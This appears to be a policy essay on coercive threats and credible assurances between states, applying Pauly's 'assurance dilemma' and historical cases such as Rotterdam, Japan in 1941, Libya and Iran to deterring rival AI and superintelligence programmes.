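Pauly calls the general problem the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a government's threat more believable tend to make its promise to withhold punishment less believable. He cites estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the count, and argues that a missing assurance often explains the failure. When North Korean-linked hackers locked 230,000 computers in 2017 and demanded payment, only about 300 victims had paid a week later. Many correctly doubted that paying would get their files back.

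A weak assurance raises the risk a threatener must create to make a leader give way. If a chance u of disaster remains even after he gives way, his critical risk rises from r* to r* + u(1 − r*). With u at 20 percent, the comfortable leader's critical risk rises from 10 to 28 percent, so a threatener who would have needed an 11 percent risk now needs more than 28 percent.

Threats that leave something to chance are especially likely to be carried out even after the target gives in, because the threatener is not in full control. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered, and prepared the raid to show that he meant it. The city gave in, but his order to hold off reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives on Rotterdam.

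Changing demands can do the same damage as poor control. In 1941 the United States stopped exporting oil to Japan, cutting off about 80 percent of its supply. When Tokyo offered concessions that summer, President Roosevelt added two more conditions, and in November, when Japan was ready to settle, he added ten. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. The political scientist Scott Sagan writes that they saw attacking a much stronger country as a desperate operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Pauly accepts that Japan's government was fanatical and that no theory of coercion fully explains its choice, but he argues that Washington helped put Japan's leaders in that desperate position.

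Pauly identifies several reasons a leader may doubt that complying will end the pressure, and each has a counterpart in AI. One is that a government may tie several demands to one punishment. If China stopped a superintelligence project, Washington might keep restricting its chips for military reasons, so it would help if Washington said beforehand which restrictions would end. Another is that other people may also be able to punish the leader. Congress or an ally could impose penalties that the president had promised to lift.

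Complying may also reveal something that invites an attack. If a government has threatened to sabotage data centres, inspections could show it exactly where they are. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein avoided revealing more about his weapons than he thought inspectors already knew, and he stopped making concessions when he decided that sanctions would never end. Pauly recommends showing the other side how much you already know, so that it gives less away by admitting it.

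History makes such promises harder to believe. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 the United States and Britain helped to overthrow its leader. North Korean officials cite Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. A bad reputation can be overcome, since Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after Washington separated its nuclear demands from the others. But President Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran three years later.

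An assurance is most believable when nobody has to act to keep it. Pauly's ideal is a threat that "loses its teeth upon the target's compliance". In 2016 Turkey threatened to send migrants into Europe unless the European Union paid to support Syrian refugees. Paying to house the refugees in Turkey made them less likely to leave. A threat to sabotage only a dangerous AI project works similarly, because once the owner dismantles the project there is nothing left to attack. Economic sanctions and threats against unrelated targets don't have this advantage, since somebody must decide to stop them.

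This kind of design matters most to leaders who would comply if they could trust the result. It won't persuade a leader who fears losing office at home, or one who wants AI dominance and has no complaint about the threatener.

### Restraint that he can reverse and defend

A leader who believes that stopping will leave him permanently behind has good reason to value restraint at −800. Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, after which a new international organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The arrangement would protect a leader from having to wait while an outsider caught up.

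It would also make cheating easier. Without shared hardware keys, Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply, and a leader who expects to dominate everyone soon has little use for a good reputation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements based only on verification could become unstable and dangerous if states thought a sudden defection was plausible. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while a rival is far from deploying AGI, but to set off a sprint near the end, when the state that is behind sees it is about to lose. He would add prize-sharing to remove the reason to sprint.

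A leader also needs a way to stop without seeming to obey, as Schelling saw and as Quek and Johnston's survey in China suggests. That is a reason to make any threat privately and let a neutral body, such as an international scientific panel, give the public reason for stopping. Trump, who has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president, could present a halt as proof of his strength. Xi could say he was keeping AI under human control, as he had promised.

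Giving a leader credit for prudence when he gives way needs no enforcement and requires little of the threatener except not claiming a victory. It helps most with the leader who has a bunker and fears losing office. If the credit removed that fear and made giving way worth 0 to him, his limit would fall from 90 to 20 percent. The same praise might be worth 50 to the cornered leader, but his limit would fall only to 85 percent because he fears his rival more than his voters.

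### Should governments stop using such threats?

The case for giving up threats of shared disaster is strongest against a cornered leader, because he will outlast a cautious threatener. But if the threatener can make restraint tolerable for him, a small risk of disaster may be enough. A leader who values winning at 100, restraint at 50 and disaster at −900 will give way if holding out carries more than a 5 percent chance of disaster.

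*Against racing to AGI* similarly concludes that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, carries much less catastrophic risk than racing and need not make military escalation more likely. Pauly thinks Washington should give up on removing North Korea's nuclear weapons any time soon and work on arms control and stable deterrence instead. For AI, a comparable approach could mean accepting that a rival will build advanced systems and asking it only to avoid the most dangerous methods.

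But a government that renounces such threats entirely loses its leverage over the comfortable leader, who would have given way at an 11 percent risk and may have been pretending to be cornered. How much a threatener loses by reassuring a leader who doesn't need it depends on the offer. He loses nothing by offering mutual restraint if he preferred that to racing, but he loses a great deal by offering half the prize.

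Renouncing the threat also wouldn't remove the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that the prospect of sabotage restrains states even without a treaty, as long as everyone recognizes the situation. Even if nobody made a threat, governments could still blunder into war over AI or lose control of AI itself.

States can point to existing dangers without adding to them. The political scientist Kenneth Oye distinguished extortion, in which someone creates a link between your action and a harm, from explanation, in which someone tells you about a link that already exists. Telling a rival that its project will probably provoke an attack is an explanation if it is true, and the rival need not trust anyone to call off the danger. But an explanation can only inform a leader who believes it, and a leader who calls warnings about AI a hoax may dismiss this one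 too.

If the danger already restrains a leader, reducing it with hotlines and better safeguards could make defiance more attractive. A comfortable leader who faces an 11 percent risk might start racing if new safeguards cut it to 5 percent. The cornered leader would race in either case, so a government loses no leverage over him by reducing the risk.
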